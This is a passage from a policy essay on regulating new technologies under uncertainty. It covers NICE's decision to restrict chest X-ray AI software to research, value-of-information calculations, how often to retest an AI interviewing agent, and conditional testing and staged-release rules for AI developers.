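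No study had measured the time to a CT scan or a diagnosis. Two had measured how long it took to read an X-ray, and neither found that the software made reading faster.

The committee thought the most promising use was to identify normal X-rays. In one study, 97% of the X-rays that the software classified as normal were normal, compared with 94% for clinicians. But members worried about false reassurance, because a clinician who expects a normal image may look at it less carefully.

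NICE asked for research on these gaps:

- the accuracy of a clinician using the software, for both suspected cancer and normal X-rays
- its effect on clinicians' decisions and the number of CT scans
- the time to a report, a scan and a diagnosis
- costs and the use of staff and equipment
- how often the software fails or rejects an image
- how well it works for people who are hard to X-ray, such as those with scoliosis or severe obesity, and for groups that could benefit most
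- what patients think of it

The committee could not tell whether the benefits of using the software would outweigh the risks, even if hospitals collected evidence as they used it. It therefore restricted the software to research. Hospitals that already had it could keep using it, but only alongside a clinician's review and as part of an evaluation.

The government had announced a £21 million fund for AI diagnostics three months earlier. NICE says evaluations in the hospitals receiving this money are meant to fill the gaps in the evidence. In February 2025 NICE removed one product, red dot, because the company no longer sold it in Britain. The only two studies of how accurately a product detected cancer itself had tested red dot, so the committee had no such studies of the remaining products.

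In February 2026, Digital Health reported that ministers had referred the topic to the new access programme "subject to further evidence". It was not one of the programme's first two topics. In June, the UK government's *AI to speed up cancer diagnosis for millions of NHS patients* promised £20 million to bring the software to every NHS trust in England by 2029. The announcement said that half of trusts already had the technology and called it "proven", although NICE had not changed its recommendation.

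The UK government reported that radiologists now analyse scans in four days on average, compared with eight days "for the most complex cases previously". The two figures may cover different mixes of cases, and extra staff or other changes could also have shortened the wait. Faster reports are valuable to patients, but reporting times don't show whether hospitals find more cancers or send more healthy people for scans.

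### Approval with research, or research first

In 2012, Karl Claxton and colleagues set out when NICE should approve a technology while research continues and when it should allow use only in research. If the technology looks worth its cost on current evidence, the choice depends mainly on how much of the spending the health service can't recover (the sunk cost), whether the service can reverse its decision, and whether research remains possible after approval.

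For example, a new scanner might have a useful life of ten years. It has a 60% chance of adding £3 million of net benefit a year and a 40% chance of losing £2 million a year, so on average it adds £1 million a year. A two-year study would establish which is true. These figures leave out the installation cost, which is sunk, and the cost of the study, which is the same either way.

If the service approves the scanner now and studies it at the same time, it gains an average of £2 million during the study. It then keeps the scanner only if the result is good, which adds an average of 0.6 × 8 × £3 million = £14.4 million. If it waits for the result, it gives up the £2 million but has only a 60% chance of having to pay for installation.

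| Policy | Net benefit if installation costs £1 million | Net benefit if installation costs £8 million |
|---|---|---|
| Approve now, study at the same time | £15.4 million | £8.4 million |
| Study first | £13.8 million | £9.6 million |
| Approve now, no study | £9 million | £2 million |

Approval with research is better if installation costs less than £5 million. At £8 million, the scanner still has a positive expected net benefit on current evidence, but the service does better by waiting. A positive expected net benefit is therefore not enough to justify immediate approval.

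Approval can also prevent the research. Patients may refuse to join a trial that could assign them to the old scanner when any hospital will give them the new one, and a company with a secure market has less reason to pay for a study. If that happened, the service would have to choose between the options in the last two rows of the table, and studying first would be better at either installation cost.

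The calculation assumes that hospitals stop using the scanner as soon as they have a bad result. Each year they keep using it after that costs an average of 40% × £2 million = £0.8 million. With installation at £1 million, two years of continued use would cancel the advantage of early approval.

Software is usually easier to cancel than a scanner, which favours approving it early. But the committee that assessed chest X-ray software couldn't establish that the products were likely to be worth their cost, so it was reasonable to call for research first.

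### What better evidence is worth

The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is the average gain from knowing the truth before deciding:

EVPI = E[max_d NB(d, θ)] − max_d E[NB(d, θ)]

Here d is a decision, θ stands for the uncertain inputs, NB is net benefit, and E is the average over all possible values of θ. In the first term, the committee learns θ and then chooses the best option. In the second, it has to choose the option that is best on average.

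Suppose the share of flawed releases in the AI appraisal is equally likely to be 1% or 9%, and the other inputs are certain. The rule's net benefit is −$23.8 million per release at 1% and $49.8 million at 9%. The average is $13 million, so a government that had to decide now would adopt the rule. If it knew the true rate, it would adopt the rule only at 9%, for an average of 0.5 × $49.8 million + 0.5 × 0 = $24.9 million. Perfect information about the flaw rate is therefore worth $24.9 million − $13 million = $11.9 million per release.

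If the rate were equally likely to be 4% or 6%, perfect information about it would be worth nothing, because the rule has a positive net benefit at either rate. A committee can therefore be uncertain about a number and still have no reason to pay for research on it.

The $11.9 million is an upper limit on a study's value because no real study removes all doubt about the flaw rate, and developers will release some models before the study ends. If a study would cost more than this, the committee can reject it without further calculation. If it would cost less, analysts calculate the expected value of sample information, which is the value of that particular study. They work out how likely each result is, what the committee would decide after it, and how much better that decision would be on average.

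Suppose investigators check 20 past releases thoroughly enough to find every serious flaw. If 1% of releases have a serious flaw, the chance of finding none is 82%. If 9% do, the chance is 15%. Finding none would reduce the probability of the higher rate from 50% to 16%. The rule would then have an expected net benefit of −$12.3 million, so the government would drop it. If the investigators found any flaws, the government would adopt the rule, as it would have without the study.

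The chance of finding none is about 48%, so the study is worth 0.48 × $12.3 million, or about $6 million per later release, which is half the value of perfect information. If 200 later releases depended on the result, the study would be worth about $1.2 billion before subtracting its own cost.

Twenty releases can be so informative only because 1% and 9% are far apart and the investigators find every flaw. If they found only half the flaws, the study's value would fall to about $850,000 per release. Better ways of recognising a dangerous model could therefore be worth more than a larger sample.

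The study also has to measure the right thing. *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* (Srivastava, 2026) applies these ideas to companies deciding whether to fund trials of AI systems. One option is a shadow run, in which the system makes decisions that nobody carries out. This can reveal the system's errors, but it provides no evidence of financial benefit.

### When to test again

A test result becomes less useful as the system and its users change. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, examine how quickly this happened with an AI agent that conducts live video job interviews for micro1, a recruitment company. Between March and August 2026, three human reviewers scored 2,611 recorded interviews in 14 batches about two weeks apart. They used a nine-part checklist that included conversation structure, delays in the agent's replies and audio quality. Zhang and Esposito compared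 the scores with the company's record of software changes and, from May, with complaints to its support desk.

Differences between the reviewers' scoring hid the agent's progress. One reviewer, who joined in May as the agent was improving, scored 0.79 standard deviations lower than a colleague on the same batches, so the raw average hardly moved over the whole period. After Zhang and Esposito corrected for the reviewers' differences, the score had risen by 0.53 standard deviations. They could make this correction only because both reviewers had scored interviews from the same batches.

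The average score also did not show that serious failures rose from 2.8% of interviews in late March to 6.3% in early May, then fell to 2.5% in August. Complaints about interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to complaints about technical problems. This fits the improvement in scores, though only some people complain after a bad interview.

Much of the agent's movement happened without any recorded change to the live software. The largest jump came in late May, seven weeks after the latest recorded change. The company may have altered a setting without recording it, the supplier may have updated the underlying model without renaming it, or the agent may have been interviewing different kinds of people.

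Zhang and Esposito estimate that after about five weeks without a test, uncertainty about the agent would be as large as the biggest change they saw around a software release. The range is wide, from 1 to 21 weeks, because 14 batches are too few for a precise estimate. The estimate also depends heavily on the late-May jump. When Zhang and Esposito accounted for that jump separately, the remaining scores were consistent with no drift between software releases. Other companies should therefore not treat five weeks as a standard lifetime for a test result.

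The study doesn't show that evaluation improved the agent, because the company evaluated it throughout and had no comparison group. Zhang and Esposito instead calculate what share of the fall in complaints would have to come from evaluation to justify its cost. The reviewers cost $7,806 a month, and in September the company received about 428 fewer complaints than it would have at the earlier rate. If each complaint costs $100 to handle, evaluation must have caused at least 18% of that reduction to pay for itself.

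They also derive a rule for the best interval between tests:

h* = √(2c ÷ (κq))

Here h* is the interval in weeks, c is the cost of one round of testing, and q is the variance (the square of the standard deviation) that unexplained changes add each week. The letter κ (kappa) is the weekly cost of each unit of variance, so it measures how much the company loses by acting on an inaccurate estimate.

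The rule minimizes the sum of two weekly costs. Testing every h weeks costs c ÷ h a week. Between tests, the added variance rises from zero to qh, so its average cost is κqh ÷ 2 a week. The sum is lowest when the two costs are equal, which gives the formula. This version applies only when random error in each round of testing is small compared with the drift between rounds.

Suppose a round of testing costs $8,000, κ is $100,000 and q is 0.01. The best interval is √(16,000 ÷ 1,000) = 4 weeks. Testing then costs $2,000 a week and outdated results cost another $2,000, for a total of $4,000 a week. The total would rise to $5,000 a week if testing took place every two weeks or every eight weeks. If the system drifted four times as fast, the best interval would halve to two weeks. Zhang and Esposito did not calculate a best interval for the interviewing agent, because they did not know c or κ.

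Frequent tests are less useful if nobody has time to act on the results. The reviewers produced results about every two weeks, and the company changed the live agent's behaviour only three times in five months. But a shortage of time can also make a test more valuable, because staff who can fix only one of two suspected faults need to know which is worse.

A regulator could schedule tests at regular intervals and add one after every known change. Attackers may find better tools for using a released AI model even if the model stays the same, so the regulator should include those tools in its estimate of drift. Srivastava proposes that companies stop relying on a safety test after 180 days. That is above the range estimated for the interviewing agent, but Srivastava presents it as a policy choice that needs checking in practice. Nobody appears to have measured q for dangerous abilities.

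### Conditional rules for AI

A government could require testing under a rule that expires on a set date, let developers release models in stages, or require them to supply data. Each option should produce evidence for a later decision.

| Rule | Evidence to collect | Later decision |
|---|---|---|
| Testing duty with an expiry date | Share of releases with serious flaws, response to alarms, length and cost of delays | Renew, redesign or end the duty |
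| Staged release | Harmful actions per task, and the share that safeguards stop, at each stage | Expand, hold or withdraw the model |
| Data duty | Every serious finding, what the developer did about it, and incidents after release | Update the estimates behind the other two rules |

The switching values in the worked appraisal indicate which data to collect. The testing duty should continue unchanged if the prevalence of flaws is above 3.6% and the other estimates hold. If developers act on fewer than 66% of alarms, the government should first try to compel them to respond.

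Claxton's conditions can also help a government decide whether to wait for more research before adopting the duty. If the research takes a year and is conclusive either way, waiting would forgo $650 million, based on 50 releases a year with an average net benefit of $13 million each. There is a 50% chance that the research would find the lower flaw rate, in which case waiting would save the set-up costs. The government should therefore adopt the duty immediately unless it adds more than $1.3 billion in unrecoverable set-up costs.

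But a duty that applies to everyone from the first day leaves no comparison group. Zhang and Esposito recommend planning ahead by recording which finding led to each repair and varying how intensively a system is evaluated. A regulator could randomly choose which releases to test more thoroughly. It could also bring developers under the duty at different times, though a shared finding might then improve models in the comparison group too.

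Staged release needs evidence about the next stage as well as the one just finished, because a system that succeeds in a small trial may not be ready for wider use. Srivastava gives an invented example of an AI system in which 1% of actions are unsafe and each unsafe action that gets through costs $200. In a trial with 300 actions a day, the company would lose $219,000 a year without any safeguards, which is within its limit of $300,000. At 1,644 actions a day, it would lose $1.2 million, and safeguards would have to stop 75% of unsafe actions to stay within the limit. The company's reviewers would stop only 31%, because they can check just 600 actions a day and catch 85% of the unsafe ones they see.

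The same applies when an AI system gains more freedom to act. Srivastava argues that evidence from a system whose actions a person must approve should never count as evidence for one that acts alone. A regulator could therefore require new tests before a developer removes human approval, even if the model hasn't changed.

### When temporary rules become permanent

Critics can reasonably object that temporary arrangements tend to become permanent. Hospitals reorganise work around new software, companies gain customers they don't want to lose, and officials may not want to admit a mistake. The chest X-ray software spread to half of England's trusts while NICE's guidance still restricted it to research. NICE's three-year limit applies only to conditional recommendations, so this guidance has no fixed review date and will be reviewed only if new evidence seems likely to change the recommendations.

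An expiry date helps only if somebody has to make a decision when it arrives. The law should specify the reviewer, the evidence and the switching values, and set aside money for the review. Otherwise, the government may renew the rule because it has no time to consider anything else.

Automatic expiry could also let an AI developer escape a testing duty it dislikes by not supplying data. Medicine mostly avoids this problem, because a company that fails to supply evidence to NICE can lose its recommendation. Missing data should therefore extend a testing duty. It should also stop a staged release from expanding, because the developer wants the release to expand.

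Extending the duty loses about $1.2 billion a year across 50 releases if the true flaw rate is 1%, while ending it loses about $2.5 billion if the rate is 9%. On those figures, the government should renew the duty if it thinks the chance of the higher rate is above 32%. It could limit any automatic extension to one year and require a new vote after that, with fines for developers that still withhold the data.
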